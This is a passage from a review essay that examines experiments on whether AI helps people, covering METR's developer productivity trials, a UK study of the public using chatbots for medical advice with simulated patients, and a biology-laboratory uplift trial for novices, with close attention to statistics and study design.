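Berger and colleagues found some more direct evidence in three studies with usable data for individual trials. Participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals about it, but not otherwise. This learning should reduce the losses when the AI is stronger. But someone who learns to accept every answer from a stronger AI will only match its score. To beat the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to reject, which is harder and may take far more than 30 trials.

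An experiment that randomly gave feedback to half of its participants would test the idea properly. It should also include people working alone with feedback, since feedback teaches them the task and could raise the human baseline. The 2026 update does not compare studies with and without feedback, so it neither supports nor weakens the objection.

### Did people have enough information?

Many experiments on AI advice conclude that people rely on it too much or too little. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that such a conclusion makes sense only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best answer from what participants saw. They examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants' decisions could be scored against a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws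 in those decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to do this in at least one condition, and seven did so in every condition. Four others described their procedure too vaguely to judge.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late. Not booking loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. With these scores, it is best to avoid any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay, even though many such flights will probably be on time. A participant who does not know the scores might reasonably book a flight with a 40% chance of delay, and the researchers would record a bad decision. If a participant who knows the scores declines that flight and it turns out to be on time, researchers who count only whether the flight was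 late would also record a bad decision.

Mismatches like this were common. Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers, and 14 paid everyone a flat rate. In some studies, the AI's accuracy during the task differed from the accuracy participants had read about beforehand.

The pooled averages still describe how well pairs performed, but this criticism weakens the explanation that people are bad at using AI. If an AI is more accurate than people and nothing on the screen or in their own knowledge indicates when it is wrong, their best strategy is to accept every answer. Synergy then can't rise above zero, and it falls below zero if people occasionally trust their own judgement instead. An average over many such experiments would be negative even if every participant behaved sensibly.

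People at work often also lack this information, so the losses may still be realistic. But if missing information causes the losses, better instructions or a clearer display might prevent them, whereas a fixed human bias would be much harder to change.

### One reader's complaints

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, has read hundreds of experimental papers on human-AI interaction, looking for methods worth trying. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) complains that the studies are too small, that researchers rarely preregister them (record the planned analysis before collecting data), and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. Collins emailed many researchers to ask for data and materials. About 20% sent them within a day, and most never replied.

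This is one reader's impression, based on papers chosen for their practical interest, and Collins did not publish a count. The complaint about data has the most outside support. Berger and colleagues also note a shortage of public datasets. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had to read some results off published graphs because the original researchers did not supply the numbers, although leaving out all estimated values barely changed either average. They also recorded whether each experiment was preregistered, but their table of moderators does not include it. Comparing preregistered experiments with the others would be a good test of whether Collins is right to worry.

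Collins doubts that the field will have a replication crisis like psychology's, because few people will rebuild a custom AI system and its interface to repeat someone else's experiment. If so, a meta-analysis is often the only check a finding gets, and it can't detect analysis choices that made the original results look stronger than they were.

### Crowdworkers gain less

Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit and supplied 164 of the 370 effects in the 2024 review. Their average gain from AI was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.66 for other participants. In the 2026 update, however, crowdworkers gained significantly less than other participants (p < .001). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests, but this one would remain significant after a correction for several dozen tests.

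The cause is unclear. Crowdworkers often have little reason to study an AI's answer carefully if they earn the same for a quick response. Their tasks may also differ from those given to students and professionals in other studies, and because the analysis examined each factor on its own, its results don't separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the tasks. Some crowdworkers in the control groups may have used a chatbot without permission, which would shrink the measured gain. This would fit the timing, because anyone can open a chatbot in another window. Most experiments in the 2024 review tested an AI that the researchers had built or simulated, which a control group could not have used.

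Studies that rely on crowdworkers may therefore understate how much generative AI helps people who want to do well and have time to learn the tool. Small-study effects probably inflate the pooled gain, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. An underestimate may lead a product team to miss an opportunity. It is more dangerous than an overestimate when a developer is assessing whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, because an attacker is likely to be far more motivated than someone completing a ten-minute task for a small fee.

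## Experienced programmers: a slowdown and the attempt to repeat it

Crowdworkers may not care how well they do, but the programmers in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, were working on software they had helped build for years. Their tasks took longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time and afterwards believed that it had. METR began a second experiment that August, but by then many programmers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI.

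### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited, taking about two hours per task.

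To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, included to adjust for the task's difficulty. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was 34%, because the tasks assigned by coin toss to allow AI happened to be slightly harder.

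Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Developers reported their own times, but this doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. On tasks with screen recordings, it was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports. The recordings also show that, with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

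Developers didn't have to use AI, so those who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Either they misjudged its effect, or they valued it for something other than speed. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They were also paid by the hour, so working more slowly didn't reduce their pay.

### What randomising tasks buys

The trial had a within-participant design. METR randomised tasks, so every developer worked both with and without AI, and this made a trial of 16 people informative. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, by the rule of thumb from the first section.

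Even so, the evidence for a slowdown is modest. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale and a p-value of about .03. The trial had 80% power only for slowdowns of 25% or more, so the 19% estimate may be too high.

The interval also describes these 16 developers better than it describes experienced programmers in general. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of them and sped up the rest. If the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, or roughly 20 percentage points, and the 16 were a random sample of a larger population, the interval for that population would run from about 1% less time to 43% more, a range that includes zero. But they were not a random sample. METR found them through professional networks and messages to active contributors, then selected about 20 of the 51 who filled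 in a form, and several of those dropped out. Giving the same developers more tasks would not show how much they differ from other programmers.

### Would practice have helped?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the training was part of a 30-minute call, so they may have been bad at using it. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with and without earlier Cursor experience. Leaving out each developer's first few AI-allowed tasks, up to eight, also made little difference. However, developers completed an average of only 8.5 such tasks each, so with eight removed, the estimate depends on the few who did many more.

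Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours, and this person's tasks took about 25% less time with AI, which suggested that long practice helps. After publication, however, a second developer who had misreported their experience told the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks changed the estimate for experienced Cursor users from a 25% reduction in time to roughly zero.

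A few more hours of practice would therefore probably not have removed the slowdown. It is unknown whether months of daily use would have, because two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from differences between individuals.

Some developers may also have overused AI because they were in a study about it, as several of them said. Becker and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this affected the slowdown. In a summary table, they describe the slowdown as similar for developers who used AI normally and those who overused it, but under the relevant graph they report a greater slowdown among those who were experimenting or using AI as much as possible. If the graph is right, the trial itself caused part of the slowdown.

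### Familiar code and chosen tasks

Critics can also object that few programmers know their code as well as these developers did. Becker and colleagues agree, and regard this familiarity as a likely cause of the slowdown. In the second half of the trial, they asked developers to rate their experience with each type of task before starting it, and the slowdown was greater on familiar tasks. Developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older data. The developers' familiarity with their code limits the result to people working on large projects they know well, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

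It's unclear which way the developers' choice of tasks biased the result. METR asked them to break up anything that would take more than two hours, and one developer said the tasks came from "the small end" of their usual work. AI might do better on small, well-defined tasks, but an expert might too.

Developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, so they couldn't choose tasks to suit the condition. They could still abandon a task afterwards, but they left similar numbers unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard, and told the researchers that the AI rule was not the reason.

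As far as Becker and colleagues know, nobody turned down the trial because of the ban on AI. But one participant told the researchers afterwards that they probably wouldn't take part again, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

### The follow-up

Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, so the models were already being replaced when the paper appeared in July. Becker and colleagues had warned that better AI might speed up the same developers on the same projects. The second experiment let them test this with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and the researchers' reasons for distrusting them.

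Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) again randomised each task, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI allowed.

| Developers | Number | Work began | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
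|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning | 10 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | 47 | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so neither group's speed-up is established. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. On the log scale, the returning developers' estimate is about 2.3 standard errors from the original one (p is about .02, if the two are independent). But this compares ten people with the original 16, and the ten who returned may have been the ones who already got on best with AI.

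The notation has already caused confusion. METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% more time to 18% less.

The result for the larger group is also inconclusive. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), analysed all the published data together and found a 6% time saving. Weighting METR's two estimates by their precision gives the same figure, with an interval from about 17% less time to 5% more.

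### The tasks nobody submitted

METR doesn't think these figures show how much AI was helping. Developers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part, and the pay cut probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because it would be too painful to be randomly assigned to do them without it. Another compared programming without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

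An invented example shows why randomisation can't correct for this. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI makes no difference to seven of them and halves the time for the other three, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer submits only the seven, even a perfectly run experiment will find no saving, because randomisation makes the comparison fair only among the submitted tasks.

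There were also problems after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mainly gave up on hard tasks, the remaining tasks done without AI would be easier, and AI would look less useful than it was. Time had also become hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

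METR concludes that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates. This assumes that developers could tell which tasks AI would help with, though the same developers had been badly wrong about its average effect. The first trial offers some support for the assumption, because the slowdown was smaller on tasks where developers expected AI to save more time, and there was none where they expected to save at least a third of their time. Developers were much too optimistic overall but did distinguish between better and worse tasks for AI, so the tasks they held back were probably among those where it helped most.

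TFD found a similar pattern in the follow-up. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller. The overall saving rose to 20% when TFD made the deliberately generous assumptions that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI helped them about as much as it did in the best cases observed. Even that might be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that took 2 hours instead of 20, but the data can't show how common such tasks were.

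### The opposite result on a set task

An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), had found a large benefit. Programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. According to details quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (2023), the researchers hired the programmers through the freelance website Upwork and gave half of them GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

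The size of the saving is uncertain, and some of the researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or its parent company, Microsoft. Still, the result probably reflects a real benefit on this kind of task. Participants wrote the program from scratch, so none of them had years of knowledge about the code that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues point out that the program was very basic and probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data. Participants could also see the automated tests their program had to pass, whereas the developers in METR's trial had to satisfy reviewers with high standards and unwritten preferences.

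The two trials differ in their participants, tasks, tools and dates, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the result. In a third trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), developers at a company who used AI completed a set task about 21% faster than those who didn't. Professionals can therefore benefit too, at least on a task that someone else has designed. People who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't support the idea that AI only helps people who program less.

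The best evidence about familiarity comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which the same developers' slowdown varied with how well they knew each type of task. But Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about such subgroups. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a broader review of 45 papers and reports, concludes that AI's effects on productivity are often positive but depend on how researchers measure it.

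Faster coding may create work for somebody else. METR counted the time developers spent revising their code after a review, but not the reviewer's time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity more than they increased the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that times individual programmers can miss this extra work, so it may overstate the benefit to their team.

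### How much faster people feel

The 2025 trial provides stronger evidence that developers overestimated AI's help than that AI slowed them down. Developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but even the favourable end of the confidence interval was a 2% increase. If AI's true effect on their speed was close to zero, they would still have overestimated its help.

It is less clear how far this applies to other people. In May 2026, METR (2026) knew of only one study, its own trial, that had compared felt and measured gains in the same people. METR had just surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% cut in time. That is far more than METR had measured in its follow-up, but the respondents were different people using newer tools. They were also self-selected,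 as only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Survey respondents were also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week building websites that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest of the week working as before. By one way of counting, the researcher is 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But the researcher would never have built the websites without AI, and they may not be worth much.

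METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

Records of people's work can reduce the reliance on memory, but researchers still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In another study, METR (2026) used a language model to make this estimate for 5,305 coding sessions by seven staff members. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher responsible thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower, partly because the sessions included only work that people had chosen to do with AI.

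### Comparing one model with the next

If programmers refuse to work without AI, researchers can compare two AI models instead. An online essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, recommends this approach, and METR has since piloted it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

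This design solves two of the follow-up's problems, because everyone gets AI and nobody can hold back tasks. But it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Researchers could in principle estimate that by multiplying the gains from one model to the next, but the errors would compound, and the chain would still have to start with a comparison against no AI from a time when people were willing to work unaided. The pilot also used only one task, so recruiting more participants would not reveal whether Fable 5 was unusually good at it.

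METR also examined internal company data and interviewed employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The assessment covers the whole company's progress, which matters more than the time taken on a two-hour task, but without random assignment it is much harder to tell how much AI contributed.

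The 2025 trial is still good evidence that early-2025 tools did not save these 16 developers time on code they knew well, and probably slowed them down. But it is a poor guide to programmers using AI now, because within months of the paper's publication METR was collecting data that suggested a speedup for the returning developers. The finding that people overestimate AI's help may hold for longer, because it concerns people's judgement as well as the tools. Researchers can easily test it in any timed trial by asking participants how much time they think AI saved them.

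## Medical advice for the public: when simulated users mislead

The programmers in METR's trial had knowledge of their code that the AI lacked. By contrast, when someone asks a chatbot about a headache, the AI has most of the medical knowledge, but only the person can describe the symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested whether members of the public and language models can combine this information. The study had 1,298 participants, far more than any of the game or programming experiments.

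Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems. They revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care it needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions worth considering. Participants, recruited online to resemble the UK's adult population, read up to two scenarios each, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group used whatever it would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

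When the models received the full text of a scenario and worked alone, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual sources, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, significantly more often than the people with a model, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a model. Using a model therefore made people worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing the level of care.

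Bean and colleagues preregistered this comparison, and similar numbers of people dropped out of each group. Their tests treated all 600 answers in a group as independent, although most people gave two. But even if the second answers added no information, the control group's lead of about 13 points in naming conditions would be about four standard errors. The study found no difference in the level of care, and the groups were large enough for the data to rule out a gain of more than about 8 points over usual sources for any of the three models.

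### Where the correct answers got lost

The table shows the relevant conditions at each stage, from the model to the person's final answer. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions people named.

| Source of help | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions in people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
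| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Usual sources | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

On average, the models' success rate fell by 26 percentage points when they had to rely on a conversation instead of the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

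To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave someone in Britain part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

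The second loss is harder to blame on what people left out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that people "struggle to get useful advice" from AI. The advice was at fault as well as the people, because two thirds of the suggestions were wrong and nothing marked the right ones.

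The scoring probably exaggerates the 60-point gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct. People named 1.33 on average. The article doesn't report how many the models named when working alone, but a model that listed four or five would have had an advantage. Longer answers gave no such advantage in choosing the level of care, which has only one right answer, and the gap there was about 13 points. Even someone who always copied the model's own choice of care would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

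### Language models in the role of patient

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have one language model play the user while another acts as the assistant. Game researchers similarly use imitation models in place of players. Bean and colleagues added a simulated version of their experiment after preregistering the study. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each scenario and model, 300 in all.

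The simulated patients did much better than real people at both naming a relevant condition (60.7% of the time) and choosing the right level of care (57.3%). They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. To test this, for each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also tended to score 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. For the level of care, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, which Bean and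 colleagues describe as weakly predictive.

That description may be slightly harsh. Nearly all the simulated scores for the level of care were 0% or 100%, while people's scores were less extreme, so the slope would have been well below 1 even if both groups had found the same scenarios hard. If the reported margins of error are 95% intervals, as they are elsewhere in the article, the slopes correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With only ten scenarios, though, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Simulated patients may help find scenarios in which people choose the wrong care, but they give a false idea of how often this happens.

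Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users performed either. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Users' lower scores are unsurprising, since choosing from listed options is easier than naming a condition unprompted. The more important result is that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. However, some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score based on six questions has a margin of error of around 30 points, which makes any real relationship hard to detect.

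### Simulated customers, students and writers

Outside medicine, simulated users are also easier for an AI to deal with than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer on the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

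Differences in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas people waited for the agent to ask. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and telling them to be realistic did not help much. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

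Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 of the benchmark's shop tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had failed all five times, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. How they chose the tasks probably explains part of this pattern. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks it always failed in simulation were probably easier than they looked.

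The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance in choosing tasks, because every group drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also matched the results for African American Vernacular English speakers less closely. An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of shop tasks, replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with a later one as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

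In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) are more positive about simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers solved maths problems or wrote documents with one of nine AI assistants and then rated it. GPT-4o then played the users. With basic instructions, the ratings from simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person it was playing, with details such as the length of their messages and how they gave feedback. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

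These results depend on having human data first, because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator would imitate. The correlations also concern which assistants people rate higher, not how often people succeed. Some of the agreement was easy to achieve, because people in the writing task rated all the assistants similarly except for two small Phi-3 models. The correlation covers 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and document type, so a simulator that put the Phi-3 models last and ranked the others at random could reach about 0.5.

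*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real people and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and narrows it somewhat by combining simulators that behave differently. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents using simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. This is sensible for choosing between versions of a product, but a developer who wants to claim that people will call an ambulance when they need one has to test people.

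### Real symptoms and newer models

None of the participants in the Oxford-led study had the symptoms they were asking about. They were paid £2.25 each and had less reason to persist than a worried patient. They also worked from a description written by doctors, whereas real patients have to put their problem into words themselves, a stage that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues most tests skip. But a real patient can answer a follow-up question that the script doesn't cover, so it is unclear whether people who were ill would have done better or worse. The study also covered only ten common conditions, a small sample of what people ask about.

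The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will benefit. A newer product's own advice can also be poor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 960 responses to written cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The test involved no users, so it can't show what people would have done with the advice.

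The largest newer study did involve people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before suggesting up to five diagnoses. Among people who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the interviewing chatbots' lists included it 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the interview style. They were about 28% more accurate than the chatbot that let users lead.

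This is good evidence that asking questions reduces the first loss, in which the model lacks information that the person could have given. It doesn't address the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the person concluded from it. Their result should therefore be compared with the 69% of conversations in which the 2024 models mentioned a relevant condition, not with the 34% of people who named one. On that basis, the newer result is not obviously better, although the cases and scoring differ too much for a precise comparison. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results of the 2024 study largely to incomplete or misleading information from users, but more of the correct answers were lost after the model had given them than before.

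Google has also tested a chatbot with 98 patients at a hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The test had no comparison group, and patients using a chatbot at home would not have a doctor watching.

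A trial in China is much closer to a replication. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with an ordinary internet search, again using written cases. The trial finished in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results.

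## Novices in a biology laboratory: what a null result can show

In the medical study, people left much of the models' good advice out of their answers. Laboratory work adds another obstacle because people must also carry out the advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the work of making a virus, so the result is relevant to whether a model is safe to release. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, but so few finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

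### Four finishers against five

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction except in safety.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but filters blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to internet access, which is the right comparison if the concern is people who can already search the web.

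Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, out of five tasks in total. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, gave p = .759. This means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would turn up about 76% of the time, not that there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

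### The largest benefit the data allow

"No significant difference" would mean something close to "no difference" only if the confidence interval were narrow. Here it is wide, and the published counts show why. Four finishers out of 77 are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 2.0% to 12.6%. Five out of 76 are compatible with 2.8% to 14.5%. AI's true benefit would be greatest if the AI group had been unlucky and the internet group lucky. Both groups are unlikely to have been at their extremes at once, so the standard method combines the two distances as squares:

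upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The observed difference was −1.4. Based on the internet group, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would finish without AI. The data can't rule out that AI would add another 69, roughly doubling that number, or that it would reduce the number who finish. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

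Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. The table compares the actual results with the team's planning assumptions and with the predictions of surveyed experts and experienced forecasters.

| | Internet | Internet and AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

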